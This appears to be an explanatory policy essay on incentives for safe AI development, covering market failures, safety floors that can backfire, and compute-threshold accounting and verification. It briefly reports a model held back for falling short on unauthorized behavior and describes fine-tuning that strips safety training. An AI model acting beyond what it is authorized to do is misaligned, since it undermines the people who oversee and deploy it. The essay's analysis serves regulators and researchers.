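# Incentives for Safe AI Development and Deployment: How to Design, Measure and Test Them

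## Why developers may need incentives to act safely

In AI policy, an incentive scheme is a rule that makes a company better or worse off depending on something measured about its conduct or its models. A government might fine a developer that skips a safety test, tax the computing power used to train a model, or shield a company from some lawsuits if it passes an audit. The company still decides what to do, but the rule changes what it gains or loses from each choice. Incentives and orders overlap, since an order backed by a fine is also an incentive scheme.

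Upstream developers in the AI supply chain, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, train general-purpose models and supply them to others. Downstream firms adapt these models or deploy them in products. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) gives the example of competing travel agencies that use a chatbot to handle customer relations. If the chatbot gives a customer unqualified legal advice about cancelling a booking, the agency's reputation suffers, even though another company trained the model.

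Frontier models are general-purpose models that are among the most capable at a given time. Few companies can afford to build them. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a state-of-the-art model costs hundreds of millions of dollars to develop, and that cost has grown about 3.5-fold a year since 2020. Products in healthcare, finance and education therefore rely on a small number of models, and a fault in one model can affect every product built on it.

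Regulators could want several kinds of conduct from these companies:

- more testing before release
- better protection of a model's weights, the numerical settings it learned in training, because a thief who copies the weights has the model
- prompt reports when something goes wrong
- money and staff for safety research
- a later release when test results are poor

Companies sometimes delay releases or put more resources into safety unprompted. *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026) reported that in September 2026 OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra, which had become more persistent at finishing tasks but fell short of the company's standard on unauthorized behavior. Two months later, Anthropic said it would delay its next model by at least six weeks to secure the model's weights and improve its alignment, meaning how well it follows human intentions and values.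 Anthropic was also moving more than 100 employees from building models to safety and security work, according to *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026).

News accounts differ on what Anthropic delayed. Nolan reports that it delayed training, while Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, reports that it delayed public release and limited employees' use of the model. A scheme that rewarded delay would have to specify which of these counts, since a company can postpone a launch while still training the model or using it internally.

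### Why a company may do too little

An *externality* is a harm or benefit that falls on people other than the company causing it, so the company has no financial reason to consider it. When someone uses an AI system to make fake sexual images of a real person, the victim is harmed but the developer loses no money. The problem is worse when harms are spread across many people, delayed or hard to trace, because then nobody can make the company pay for them.

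Benefits leak out too. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, argues that exploratory safety research costs a lot up front and spills over to rivals, so the firm that pays for it collects only part of the return. (Trout works for a company that underwrites AI risks and favors mandatory insurance, but the point about spillovers is standard economics, and is the usual argument for public research grants.)

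Competition discourages caution because a developer that holds a model back for more tests may lose customers to a rival that does not. Formal models of this problem go back at least to 2016, when Armstrong and colleagues showed how competition can lead development teams to skimp on safety, a result that *The Tragedy of Productivity* (2025) summarizes. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei, warns of a race to the bottom driven by commercial incentives. He argues that developers could do safety work without giving up commercial advantage if they slowed down together.

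Trout adds that a startup's owners may fear falling behind far more than a rare lawsuit, because a startup that misses its growth targets can lose its investors and be forced into a sale. This part of the argument relied on companies running enormous losses, but Karpf (2026) notes in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Anthropic had two consecutive profitable quarters by September 2026. The race for market share, which Karpf calls "a recipe for the worst possible outcomes", continued despite those profits.

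Developers also know things that customers and regulators mostly don't, such as what data they used, which safety problems came up along the way and how a model did on internal tests. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) connects this to the economist George Akerlof's 1970 account of the used-car market. Sellers know which cars are faulty and buyers do not, so buyers offer only what an average car is worth, and the owners of good cars stop selling. Likewise, a developer that spends heavily on safety but cannot prove it cannot charge extra for it. An independent audit can help because a careless company would find it costly to fake. Without some way to look inside companies, regulators also cannot tell which ones to fine and which to reward.

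The evidence on the size of the resulting shortfall is suggestive at best. Trout cites press reports of leading firms that rushed tests for dangerous capabilities or ran them only after release, and a survey in which 70% of machine learning experts wanted safety research to get more priority. Both fit the theory, but they can't be used to set a tax rate, because the press is more likely to report bad conduct than good, and an opinion about priorities can't be converted into a sum of money.

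### What the market already rewards

A company's own interest may be enough to make it fix many faults. For example, chatbots are prone to "hallucinating", or presenting fabricated claims as fact. Customers notice this and keep unreliable systems out of high-stakes work. The firm that solved the problem would gain a large advantage, so Trout argues that developers surely spend a good deal on it without any law requiring them to. The same incentive applies to most frequent faults that affect paying customers. It is weak for rare catastrophes, because a company that prevents one has little to show buyers.

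Tsoy reaches a partly similar result with a mathematical model of one upstream developer and several competing downstream firms. Each downstream firm bears the cost of its own accidents, and a firm that cuts that cost takes business from its rivals. Competition therefore generally pushes the downstream firms to spend more on safety than would maximize the industry's joint profit. The upstream developer may spend too little, because it bargains with each firm over access fees and captures only part of what its safety work is worth to them. The model offers limited reassurance because it covers lower-impact errors that shrink predictably with more safety data, not catastrophic risks. Its main measure of welfare also leaves out direct harm to consumers from accidents, so downstream firms could spend more than would maximize joint profit and still not spend enough.

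Reputation influences recruits and investors as well as customers. In a later essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) describes asking new hires to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's practices had persuaded them to join. Amodei writes that those companies almost always took more interest in the practice afterward. This account comes from an executive whose strategy depends on its being true. Anthropic's shares also rose roughly 7% at the opening after it announced its delay. This at least shows that investors do not always punish caution, although one morning's price cannot isolate the effect of the delay.

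More developers now have frontier safety frameworks, which set out the tests and protections they intend to apply as models grow more capable. At least 12 companies had one by November 2025, more than double the earlier number, according to that month's update to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025). But the *International AI Safety Report 2026* found few outside assessments of whether companies comply with their frameworks, and it cites a study showing that companies had kept only some of their earlier voluntary commitments.

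Tomei, Jain and Franklin (2025), in *AI Governance through Markets*, make the general case for building on these forces. They point to insurers, who charge more for risky conduct, to auditors, who verify a company's claims, to large buyers, who set standards for suppliers, and to investors, who investigate before they commit money. Their account of an investor's decision uses a simple formula for the risk-adjusted value (RAV) of an AI project:

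$$\text{RAV} = E(X) - \lambda\,\sigma(X)$$

Here $E(X)$ is the average return the investor expects, $\sigma(X)$ is how widely the return might vary, and $\lambda$ is how much the investor dislikes that uncertainty. A company that shows its risks are small looks more valuable and can raise money on better terms. Investors who lack information may avoid sound projects or fund reckless ones. The paper's main proposal is therefore standardized disclosure, which would let insurers, buyers and investors compare companies.

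In the formula, $E(X)$ counts the investor's private return, so harm to outsiders enters only if someone makes the company pay for it. In one of the paper's cases, the 2010 Deepwater Horizon oil spill, BP paid $65 billion in clean-up costs and legal settlements, its market value fell by 55%, and investors pressed it to disclose its risks and change course. That pressure came after the disaster, and investors had costs to worry about largely because the law required BP to pay. Tomei and colleagues do not claim that market forces alone can protect society. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* goes further, arguing that where the externality is large and the information gap is deep, disclosure will not restore the incentive to act safely, so liability rules must do so.

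The case for public incentives is strongest for harms that are rare, delayed or borne by outsiders, and weakest for everyday faults that customers can see.

### The parts of a scheme

Any incentive scheme has a target, a measure, a payoff, a check and a consequence. Suppose a government sets the target of getting upstream developers to guard their model weights better. The measure could be how a developer fares when hired testers try to break in, and the payoff could be a tax credit for a good result. As a check, an inspector could repeat a sample of the tests. As a consequence, a developer that had misreported its results would repay the credit with a penalty. If any one of these parts is missing, the others stop working. Without the check, for example, the credit would go to the developers that reported the best results, even if their reports were false.

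The whole must also meet a condition: the safe choice has to pay the company at least as much as the unsafe one. In symbols,

$$\pi_{\text{safe}} + R \;\geq\; \pi_{\text{unsafe}} - C$$

where the two $\pi$ terms are the company's profits without the scheme, $R$ is what the scheme adds for safe conduct, and $C$ is the average cost it adds for unsafe conduct. Take an invented case in which six more weeks of testing would cost a developer $300 million in lost profit. A reward of $100 million and an expected penalty of $200 million would just close the gap. $C$ is an average over the times inspectors catch the company and the times they don't, so an enormous fine that they seldom impose adds little.

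This inequality does not include harm to the public, which determines whether the safe conduct is worth inducing. If the six weeks of testing would prevent only $50 million in expected harm, a scheme that induces the delay is not worthwhile. Where customers already leave careless companies, $\pi_{\text{unsafe}}$ is low, so little additional incentive is needed.

Governments have a range of tools for changing $R$ and $C$.

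| Tool | What it does to the company |
|---|---|
| Fine | It pays a penalty when a regulator finds that it broke a rule. |
| Tax | It pays for each unit of something, such as computing power, even if it broke no rule. |
| Tradable permit | It needs a right for each unit of something capped, and may sell rights it does not use. |
| Allocation limit | It may devote only a set share of its computing power to a given purpose. |
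| Reward | It receives money or another advantage for doing better than the minimum. |
| Liability | It pays the people its models harm. |
| Safe harbour | It gains full or partial legal protection if it meets stated conditions. |

### What a scheme can attach to

No one can directly measure how dangerous a model is, so regulators have to use a *proxy*, a measurable quantity that stands in for the danger. A common proxy is training compute, the total number of floating-point operations (FLOP) used to produce a model, under a stated counting rule. One FLOP is a single piece of arithmetic, such as an addition or a multiplication. A compute threshold is an amount of training compute above which legal duties apply. Results on safety tests are the other obvious proxy.

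A proxy can fail even when everyone is honest. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an experiment in which researchers trained language models to sound warm. The models became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as endorsing conspiracy theories or giving unsafe medical advice, yet scored about as well as more reliable models on standard tests. Once money depends on the proxy, it can also fail through *gaming*, which means improving the measured quantity without improving what it stands for. For example, a developer facing a compute threshold could split one training job across several cloud accounts so that no provider sees the total.

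Much of the work of making proxies harder to game belongs to technical AI governance. Reuel, Bucknall and colleagues (2025) name and map this field in *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance*, defining it as "technical analysis and tools for supporting the effective governance of AI". Unlike AI safety research, it does not aim to make models safer directly. It can identify where a government needs to step in, inform the choice between policies, and improve the options by supplying mechanisms for enforcing rules, creating incentives or complying with requirements. They give the example of a reliable way to test a model without access to its inner workings, which would let independent auditors check far more than they can now.

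The field's tools correspond fairly well to the parts of an incentive scheme. The measure comes from what Reuel and colleagues call assessment, the ability to evaluate a system. The check comes from verification, the ability to confirm a developer's claims. Some security research is relevant to the consequence, such as work on hardware that could enforce limits on how a company uses its chips.

Many of these tools are still hypothetical, and Reuel and colleagues do not claim that all of them are feasible. Some could do harm. For example, hardware that reveals large training runs to a regulator could also let a government spy on legitimate users of the same chips. Cloud companies already collect a good deal of data about their customers' workloads, but researchers do not yet know whether that data can reliably distinguish training a model from running one, without exposing private details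 and even when a customer adds noise to hide the difference. A tax on training compute would depend on being able to make that distinction.

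## Whom to bind and how strict to be

A safety rule can bind upstream developers, downstream firms or both. A duty on one can change how much safety work the other does, and under some conditions a weak duty on the wrong party leaves the finished product less safe than no duty would.

### Upstream, downstream or both

Upstream developers are easier to regulate because they are few and rich. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, notes that the two main American state laws on frontier models, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, place duties only on model developers. An earlier California bill, SB 1047, would also have bound compute providers and auditors, but the governor vetoed it in 2024.

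Downstream firms can undo a developer's safety work. Many fine-tune a model, training it further on a smaller dataset to suit a particular job. *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* (Williams, Schuett and Anderljung, 2025) reviews experiments in which researchers cheaply removed a model's safety training while keeping most of its abilities. In one study, fine-tuning on harmless data weakened the safeguards by accident. Downstream firms can also make a model more capable, and so more dangerous if misused. Most of the techniques in one study the paper cites improved test results more than a fivefold increase in training compute would have, and fine-tuning typically cost less than 1% as much as the original training.

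Binding every downstream firm is hard, though. Hugging Face, a site for sharing models, hosted over 900,000 of them by early 2025, and many appeared to be modified versions of existing ones. The number of organizations using OpenAI's models through Microsoft's cloud grew from about 1,000 to 18,000 during 2023. An inspector could visit only a tiny fraction of downstream firms. Many of these firms are small, so a fixed compliance cost hurts them more. They may also lack the access to tell what their changes did to the model's safeguards.

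Another option is to make the upstream developer responsible for limiting risky modifications. Williams and colleagues suggest that it could

- test how easily fine-tuning strips out the safeguards
- vet customers before letting them modify the model
- watch for fine-tuning on dangerous material, such as data about biological weapons, and cut off access
- refuse, or check more closely, any modification that uses more than a set amount of compute, such as 10% of what the original training took

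These duties work only while the developer controls access. Once it publishes a model's weights, it can't take them back or see what people do with them. A developer held responsible for its customers' changes to a model may also forbid harmless changes.

Williams and colleagues conclude that upstream rules of this sort will be necessary, and that governments should add direct duties only for downstream firms that can still raise risk to an unacceptable level. That seems right as a starting point, but they found surprisingly few verified cases of a modification causing real harm, so nobody yet knows how many such firms there are. Some American states already go further. According to MultiState's *How States Are Approaching AI Developer Definitions in AI Legislation*, Colorado's SB 205 extends a developer's duties to anyone who intentionally and substantially modifies a system, though the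 law mainly covers discrimination rather than catastrophe.

### The model or the company

A regulator that has decided to bind upstream developers must still decide which ones to cover. SB 1047 based coverage on the model. Its duties applied to models trained with more than $10^{26}$ FLOP, and a later amendment added a minimum training cost of $100 million. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, argue for basing coverage on the company instead. Their sample wording covers any company that spent more than $1 billion on general-purpose AI research and development in the past year, or plans to in the current one.

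Part of their case is that compute thresholds become outdated as training methods change. In September 2024, the month SB 1047 was vetoed, OpenAI released o1-mini and a preview of the larger o1, both trained to reason at length before answering. The smaller model, o1-mini, beat many frontier models at mathematics and coding, yet its training compute almost certainly fell below the bill's threshold. A company's yearly spending changes more slowly than its training methods and is easier for legislators to track.

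Their stronger argument is that some dangers aren't tied to any one model. A developer may guard a valuable algorithm poorly, fail to screen staff who could sabotage its systems, or quietly abolish an internal safety committee. A rule about models with certain properties doesn't cover these dangers. It also has to define what counts as a new model, which is awkward when developers keep adjusting and combining old ones. A company-based rule can instead require the company to report regularly on any dangerous abilities it has found in any of its models.

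Ball and Ramakrishnan point out that regulating any model that shows a dangerous ability, instead of using proxies, would reward developers for not looking for such abilities. If finding one brings a company under expensive rules, the company can save money by running fewer tests.

A company could try to escape a spending threshold by dividing its research among subsidiaries. American law can already treat related companies as one, for example in banking and labor law, and this would be easy to spot with perhaps five to ten firms at the frontier. A more serious problem is that dangerous abilities may spread to cheaper models built by companies well below the threshold. Ball and Ramakrishnan admit they have no very good answer to this, but they still expect the leading companies to need their own rules, since new dangers are likely to appear at those companies first.

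Legislators have mostly combined the two approaches. The Future of Privacy Forum's *SB 53 RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2026) shows that California and New York both use a compute threshold to define a frontier model and $500 million in annual revenue to define a large developer. New York's law originally differed, but a March 2026 amendment brought it into line with California's, according to IAPP's *The new frontier*. Revenue is a weaker test of who is at the frontier than research spending, because a new company can raise and spend billions before it sells much. A Michigan bill, HB 4668, relies on spending alone. It would cover any company that spent at least $100 million over the past year, including at least $5 million on one model, according to Reason Foundation's *California's AI law works by staying narrow*.

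A company-based trigger fits better for company-wide duties, such as guarding secrets or reporting incidents. A safety floor, the minimum level of safety required to sell or release a model, still has to apply to a model or product.

### How a weak floor can lower safety

A government might set a safety floor for finished products only, which would bind only downstream firms. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) uses a mathematical game to show that such a floor, if set too low, can do harm rather than merely have no effect.

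The game has one upstream developer and one downstream firm, and it runs in this order:

1. The regulator announces a floor for the developer, the downstream firm, both or neither.
2. The two companies agree how to split the product's revenue.
3. The developer brings the model to safety level $b_0$ and pays for that work.
4. The downstream firm raises safety to $b_1$ and pays for the increase, or walks away, in which case both earn nothing.

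Safer products bring in more revenue, and each extra unit of safety costs more than the one before. The following numbers are a simplification made up for illustration, with revenue split equally. Final safety $b_1$ earns each side $2b_1$, so the profits are

$$\text{developer: } 2b_1 - b_0^2 \qquad\qquad \text{downstream firm: } 2b_1 - (b_1 - b_0)^2$$

The downstream firm moves last. It gains 2 from each unit of safety it adds, so it adds safety until the marginal cost reaches 2, which happens at 1 unit, whatever the developer has done. The developer anticipates this and expects to earn $2(b_0 + 1) - b_0^2$ if it provides $b_0$ units itself, which is highest at $b_0 = 1$. Without rules, final safety is therefore 2 and each side earns 3.

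Now suppose the downstream firm must reach 1.8, which is below the 2 that the companies already reach. If the developer does no safety work, the downstream firm has to reach 1.8 alone. This costs it $1.8^2 = 3.24$ and leaves a profit of 0.36, so it complies rather than withdraw. The developer collects 3.6 and pays nothing, which leaves it with more than the 3 it earned before. Final safety therefore drops from 2 to 1.8.

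The floor does this by protecting the developer from the effects of its own neglect. Without a floor, a developer that did nothing would have a product at safety level 1 and earn only 2. The floor guarantees that someone else will raise the product to safety level 1.8.

The same reasoning shows which floors backfire. If the developer does nothing under a floor $F$, it earns $2F$, which is more than 3 when $F$ is above 1.5. The downstream firm earns $2F - F^2$, so it stays in business if $F$ is at most 2. Every floor between 1.5 and 2 therefore lowers final safety, while a lower floor has no effect.

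| Floor on developer | Floor on downstream firm | Developer's safety level | Final safety | Developer earns | Downstream firm earns |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 1 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| None | 1.8 | 0 | 1.8 | 3.6 | 0.36 |
| 1 | 1.8 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| None | 3 | 0.55 | 3 | 5.7 | 0 |
| 2 | 4 | 2 | 4 | 4 | 4 |

Adding a floor of 1 on the developer restores final safety to 2. A floor of 0.5 would be too low, because the developer would do only the required minimum, earn 3.35, and still leave final safety at 1.8.

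A strict floor on the downstream firm alone raises safety, but the developer takes all the profit. With a floor of 3, the developer does just enough work to keep the downstream firm from pulling out. In a real market, with many small firms, some would misjudge this and close.

The last row is the most encouraging. Floors of 2 and 4 double final safety and leave both companies richer. They couldn't reach this result by a promise alone, because once the developer had built to 2, the downstream firm would do better to add 1 unit (and earn 5) than the promised 2 units (and earn 4). The developer would foresee this and not build to 2. Laufer and colleagues call regulation of this kind a commitment device, and suggest that it may help explain why some AI companies ask to be regulated. (A company may also like rules that hurt its rivals more.)

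Floors can backfire with other numbers too. Laufer and colleagues prove that, with costs of this shape, some floor just below the unregulated level backfires whenever both sides get some of the revenue. The range of floors that backfire is wider when the developer takes a larger share. Laufer and colleagues also solved 49,686 versions of a game in which companies choose performance as well as safety. Floors backfired there too, mostly when they were weak and fell mainly on the downstream firm. A floor at or above the level the companies would reach without regulation cannot backfire, so a regulator needs to know that level before setting a floor.

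### A supply chain where floors do not backfire

Tsoy reaches a different result with several competing downstream firms. The developer first decides how much to invest in safety, then bargains with each firm over an access fee. Each firm then does its own safety work and decides how much to sell. Safety work here means collecting training data, and accidents become rarer as data accumulates, along the lines of the scaling laws that researchers have measured for language models. A firm's cost per unit sold is

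$$c = a + \frac{b}{(k + n^{\rho})^{\beta}}$$

where $a$ is the cost that more safety data can't reduce, $b$ is how much is at stake in avoidable accidents, $k$ is the firm's own safety data, and $n$ is the developer's. The exponent $\rho$, between 0 and 1, reflects that the developer's general data suits a firm's task less well than the firm's own. $\beta$ sets how fast accidents decline.

Each firm has a total level of safety, $k_m$, at which more data stops paying for itself. It supplies whatever the developer has not:

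$$k^{*} = \max(0,\; k_m - n^{\rho})$$

A floor below $k_m$ has no effect, because the firms would meet it anyway. A floor above $k_m$ makes them do more and never makes the developer do less. If the floor is too high, firms may stop using the AI model.

Tsoy worries that the developer may invest too little in safety because it keeps only part of the value that work creates. The firms that benefit might together be willing to pay for more of it, but each bargains alone. A subsidy to the developer could help, and the government could recover some of the money by taxing those firms.

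Auditing the developer against a minimum never lowers final safety, but it may not raise it either: while the firms are still adding safety work to reach $k_m$, they do less as the developer does more. Auditing can still save money, because the developer does the work once for all the firms. Fines for accidents raise safety but reduce everyone's profits. Subsidies raise both safety and profits at public expense, provided they go to the firms when the firms do safety work of their own, and to the developer otherwise. All of these results assume perfect enforcement.

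Competition pushes the downstream firms to outdo one another on safety, but it also shrinks the profits that pay for safety work. *The Economics of AI Supply Chain Regulation* (Qian, Mehra and Liu, 2026) finds a similar tension in product quality. In the paper's analysis, policies that lower downstream prices can weaken firms' incentive to invest in fine-tuning, while policies that make firms compete on quality, such as bans on misleading claims about AI products, always benefit consumers.

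The accidents in Tsoy's formula cost the firm money and decline smoothly with more data. Neither is likely to be true of the catastrophic risks that Tsoy leaves out, such as a model that helps someone build a biological weapon. The game in Laufer and colleagues has a related limit, because safety in it always earns revenue. A weak floor is mostly at risk of backfiring for the kinds of safety that customers already pay extra for, because companies would supply little of the other kinds without a rule, leaving little for the floor to reduce.

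### Why the two results differ

Tsoy attributes the difference to Laufer and colleagues using stylized costs and not modeling downstream competition and bargaining directly. The timing of payment and the shape of costs explain more of the difference than competition does. Competition is probably not the cause, since Tsoy's result holds even when the firms' products barely compete.

In Laufer and colleagues' game, the companies fix the revenue split before anyone invests. A developer that then neglects safety leaves its partner with a large bill and still collects its full share. In Tsoy's version, the fee is set after the developer has done its work, so a partner that faces a large bill pays less for access.

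With nothing else changed, the backfiring in the worked example disappears if the two sides wait until the developer has finished and then split equally whatever the product will earn after the downstream firm's safety costs. The downstream firm, now paying a fixed fee, adds 2 units. A developer that builds to 1 ends up with 3, and one that does nothing ends up with 2. A floor of 1.8 changes neither figure, and a floor high enough to have an effect makes doing nothing even less attractive.

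Costs matter because they determine what a downstream firm does when it receives a less safe model. In Laufer and colleagues' analysis, the firm adds the same amount of safety regardless, so without a floor, the developer's neglect makes the final product less safe and reduces the developer's revenue. In Tsoy's analysis, downstream firms make up the shortfall themselves, so a floor below their own target gives the developer no extra protection.

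### Finding out which one fits

Contracts are the easiest place to look. A regulator could ask developers and a sample of their customers when they set prices, for how long, and whether a customer can renegotiate or leave if a new version turns out less safe. Long contracts with a fixed revenue share are the warning sign. Usage fees, which Qian and colleagues describe as the norm for fine-tuned models, fall between the two cases because a developer may post the price in advance, but a customer who isn't locked in can buy elsewhere.

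A regulator could use model updates to test how downstream firms respond. It could run the same safety tests on the old and new versions and on the products built from them, and ask the firms what they spent on safety before and after the update. If the new version is safer and the products improve by about as much, firms are adding a fixed amount of safety, as Laufer and colleagues assume. If the products are no safer and firms have cut their own spending, Tsoy's account fits better. The results may differ by industry.

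Once a safety floor applies to downstream products, the regulator should keep testing the developer's model as well as the products. In Laufer and colleagues' game, whenever a floor backfires, the product ends up exactly at it. But products clustered just above the floor don't prove that it backfired, since a floor that raised the worst products would produce the same cluster. If products that used to be safer have dropped to the floor, and the developer's model has also become less safe, the floor is probably doing harm.

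Measuring any of this before the first rule takes effect would cause some delay, and a regulator may have to act sooner. In that case it is safer to regulate the developer first. A floor on the developer alone does not lower final safety in either analysis, unless it is so strict that the developer leaves the market. In the worked example, a floor of 1.5 on the developer alone raises final safety from 2 to 2.5 and reduces the developer's profit by a quarter of a unit.

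## Measuring the computing power developers use

To regulate upstream developers, a government needs something about them to measure, and legislators have mostly chosen training compute. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (Casper, Bailey and Schreier, 2025) repeats the usual reasons: compute tends to rise with a model's abilities and risks, it can be expressed as a number, and outsiders can verify it. Developers also have to reserve chips before training starts, so they know roughly how much compute a model will take long before anyone can test it. Paying for the chips and electricity leaves a record in invoices.

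European Union law presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" once its training compute passes $10^{25}$ FLOP. Its developer must then evaluate the model, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure. California and New York set the threshold ten times higher, at $10^{26}$ FLOP.

### Estimating training compute

The standard estimate for a language model is

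$$C \approx 6 \times P \times D$$

where $P$ is the number of parameters (the model's weights) and $D$ is the number of tokens, or fragments of words, that the model processes in training. For each token, the chips do about two operations per parameter to make a prediction, and about four more to work out how to adjust the parameters afterward.

A model with 70 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens therefore takes

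$$6 \times (70 \times 10^{9}) \times (15 \times 10^{12}) = 6.3 \times 10^{24}\ \text{FLOP}$$

which is a little under two-thirds of the EU threshold.

The formula suits "dense" models, which use every parameter for every token. Many newer models use only some of their parameters for each token, and for those $P$ should include only the active ones. The formula leaves out the text a model generates during reinforcement learning, a later stage of training in which the model attempts tasks and is rewarded for good results. If a model has a lot of this training, $6PD$ can be well below the true total.

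The other common method starts from the hardware. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) give it as

$$C = N \times L \times H \times U$$

where $N$ is the number of chips, $L$ is how long they ran in seconds, $H$ is each chip's top speed and $U$ is the share of that speed they achieved. In one example the Commission uses Nvidia's H100 chip, with a top speed of 989 trillion operations per second, and assumes 50% utilization. On those figures, the 70-billion-parameter model would take about 3.5 million chip-hours, or 15 days on 10,000 chips.

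An outsider with the cloud bill would know $N$ and $L$ but would have to guess $U$. If the chips achieved only 30% of their top speed, the same bill would correspond to $3.8 \times 10^{24}$ FLOP. Having both estimates therefore helps, because a developer that understated its token count would also have to explain why its chips had been so slow.

### What goes into the total

Suppose the developer used a larger model, with 500 billion parameters, to write some of the training text. Running a model takes about two operations per parameter for each token, so writing 5 trillion tokens adds $5 \times 10^{24}$ FLOP. If the EU rule includes this computing power, the total rises to $1.13 \times 10^{25}$ FLOP, which is over the threshold.

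The EU guidelines do count it, unless the generated text is publicly accessible. They also count the computing power used to generate text that the developer then discarded. This matters because developers often generate many samples and keep only the best. If the developer in the example kept a tenth of the text and had to count only that tenth, its total would be $6.8 \times 10^{24}$, which is below the threshold.

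The European Commission's guidelines generally ask developers to count all compute that contributed to a model's capabilities. However, developers can leave out compute used for testing the finished model, for research that helped only by teaching their staff something, and for training a "teacher" model whose outputs a smaller model learns to imitate, a technique called distillation. The guidelines are not binding, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them.

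California's SB 53 is much less detailed. Developers must count the computing power used for the original training run and for any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modifications. The law's definition does not mention synthetic data, teacher models or abandoned runs, so a developer and a regulator could reasonably disagree about whether to count them.

The following made-up project shows how much the counting rule can matter. The teacher is the developer's own 500-billion-parameter model, which it never released.

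| Work | FLOP | EU guidelines | SB 53 | Casper and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main training run | $6.3 \times 10^{24}$ | Count | Count | Count |
| Writing private synthetic data | $5 \times 10^{24}$ | Count | Unclear | Count |
| Training the teacher | $2 \times 10^{25}$ | Leave out | Unclear | Count |
| Abandoned experiments | $3 \times 10^{24}$ | Leave out | Unclear | Count |
| Training the model to refuse criminal requests | $10^{23}$ | Count | Count | Leave out |
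| Tests for dangerous abilities | $10^{23}$ | Leave out | Unclear | Leave out |
| **Total** | | $1.14 \times 10^{25}$ | At least $6.4 \times 10^{24}$ | $3.43 \times 10^{25}$ |

The highest total is more than five times the lowest, and most of the difference comes from the teacher model. Casper and colleagues give a real example of this problem. The Chinese company DeepSeek reported that its V3 model cost less than $6 million to develop, but that figure left out the cost of the stronger model V3 had learned from.

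The EU also accepts estimates with an error of up to 30%. A developer could therefore honestly report $8 \times 10^{24}$ FLOP after using $1.04 \times 10^{25}$, so a sensible regulator would look more closely at any reported figure above about $7.7 \times 10^{24}$.

### Counting rules that don't discourage safety work

Casper and colleagues propose seven principles for counting cost and compute:

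1. Count everything the developer spends on the technical work of a project, including abandoned versions and teacher models.
2. Leave out open resources that the developer got for free from others.
3. Leave out work done only to reduce risks to society.
4. Accept reasonable estimates where exact figures are not practical.
5. Require an itemized report that someone can audit.
6. Set separate thresholds for cost and for compute, so that crossing either one triggers the rules.
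7. Update the thresholds and counting standards regularly.

Casper and colleagues' first principle conflicts with a recommendation from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, to leave out discarded branches of a project. They argue that leaving these out would let developers move much of their work into exempt categories. Their second principle also has a loophole, because a developer could publish a half-finished model, download it again and count only the remaining work. They suggest closing it by counting anything the same developer released in roughly the previous six months.

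Separate thresholds for cost and compute make it harder for developers to avoid a rule by swapping one for the other. For example, developers could pay human writers for text, which is expensive but takes no compute, or generate it cheaply with a model, which takes a lot of compute.

The third principle matters most for incentives. Suppose a developer has used $9.8 \times 10^{24}$ FLOP on a model and wants to use another $3 \times 10^{23}$ to teach it to refuse criminal requests. Under the EU guidelines, this training counts because it changes the model's parameters. It would bring the total to $1.01 \times 10^{25}$, above the threshold for the systemic-risk duties. The developer could avoid those duties by skipping the safety training. The EU's exception for tests does not cover this training.

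An exemption for safety training would fix this but would be hard to police, because much of that training, such as teaching a model to follow instructions closely, also makes the model more useful. Casper and colleagues would exempt only work that has no side effect on capabilities, and would require the developer to justify each exemption in its report. With a threshold, the problem affects only developers close to it. The problem would be more serious under a tax, because every additional FLOP would cost money.

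### Checking a developer's figure

Cloud companies know how many chips a customer rented and for how long, so their records are a natural way to check how much computing power a developer rents. The records are less useful when a developer owns its data centers or divides a job among several providers. Reuel and colleagues also found that nobody yet knows how reliably a cloud company can tell training from ordinary use.

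A chip registry would record who owns each advanced chip and where it is. From this, a regulator could estimate the most computing a company could have done. At 50% utilization, a company with 1,000 H100s would need more than six years to reach a threshold of $10^{26}$ FLOP, so a regulator could safely ignore that company. A company with 100,000 H100s could reach the threshold in 23 days. For the companies that matter most, a regulator could therefore learn from the registry that they were able to cross the threshold, but not whether they did.

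In 2023 Yonadav Shavit, in *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?*, proposed having the chips themselves keep evidence. The scheme would work roughly like this:

1. Each chip occasionally stores a fingerprint of the model weights in its memory.
2. The developer keeps a transcript of each training run, with the data, the settings and copies of the model at different stages.
3. Inspectors pick chips at random and check that their fingerprints match a run the developer declared.
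4. They repeat short stretches of the training to check that the transcript is genuine.
5. Governments track chip sales, so that a company can't train on chips the inspectors don't know about.

Random inspection requires fewer checks when a secret run uses a larger share of a company's chips. If the run used a fraction $f$ of the chips and inspectors sample $s$ chips, the chance that the sample includes at least one chip from the run is $1 - (1-f)^s$. For a run on 5% of the chips, a sample of 10 gives a 40% chance and a sample of 60 gives 95%. For a run on 1% of the chips, inspectors would need to sample about 300 for a 95% chance.

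Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud later developed methods for the transcript check and tested them on language models far smaller than frontier models. More recent plans from companies and researchers rely on access to a company's records instead of new chip features. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) proposes that companies log every job with its chip-hours, chip type, model and data. The log is designed for auditing how a company divides its compute, but an auditor could also use it to add up the compute that went into one model.

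In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, Anthropic says it plans to give outside evaluators access to systems and data comparable to what its own risk assessors have. OpenAI has also committed to embedded evaluators, according to the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心 (*Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型*, 2026). An evaluator inside a company could compare its job logs with its invoices and electricity use, because it would be difficult to falsify all these records consistently.

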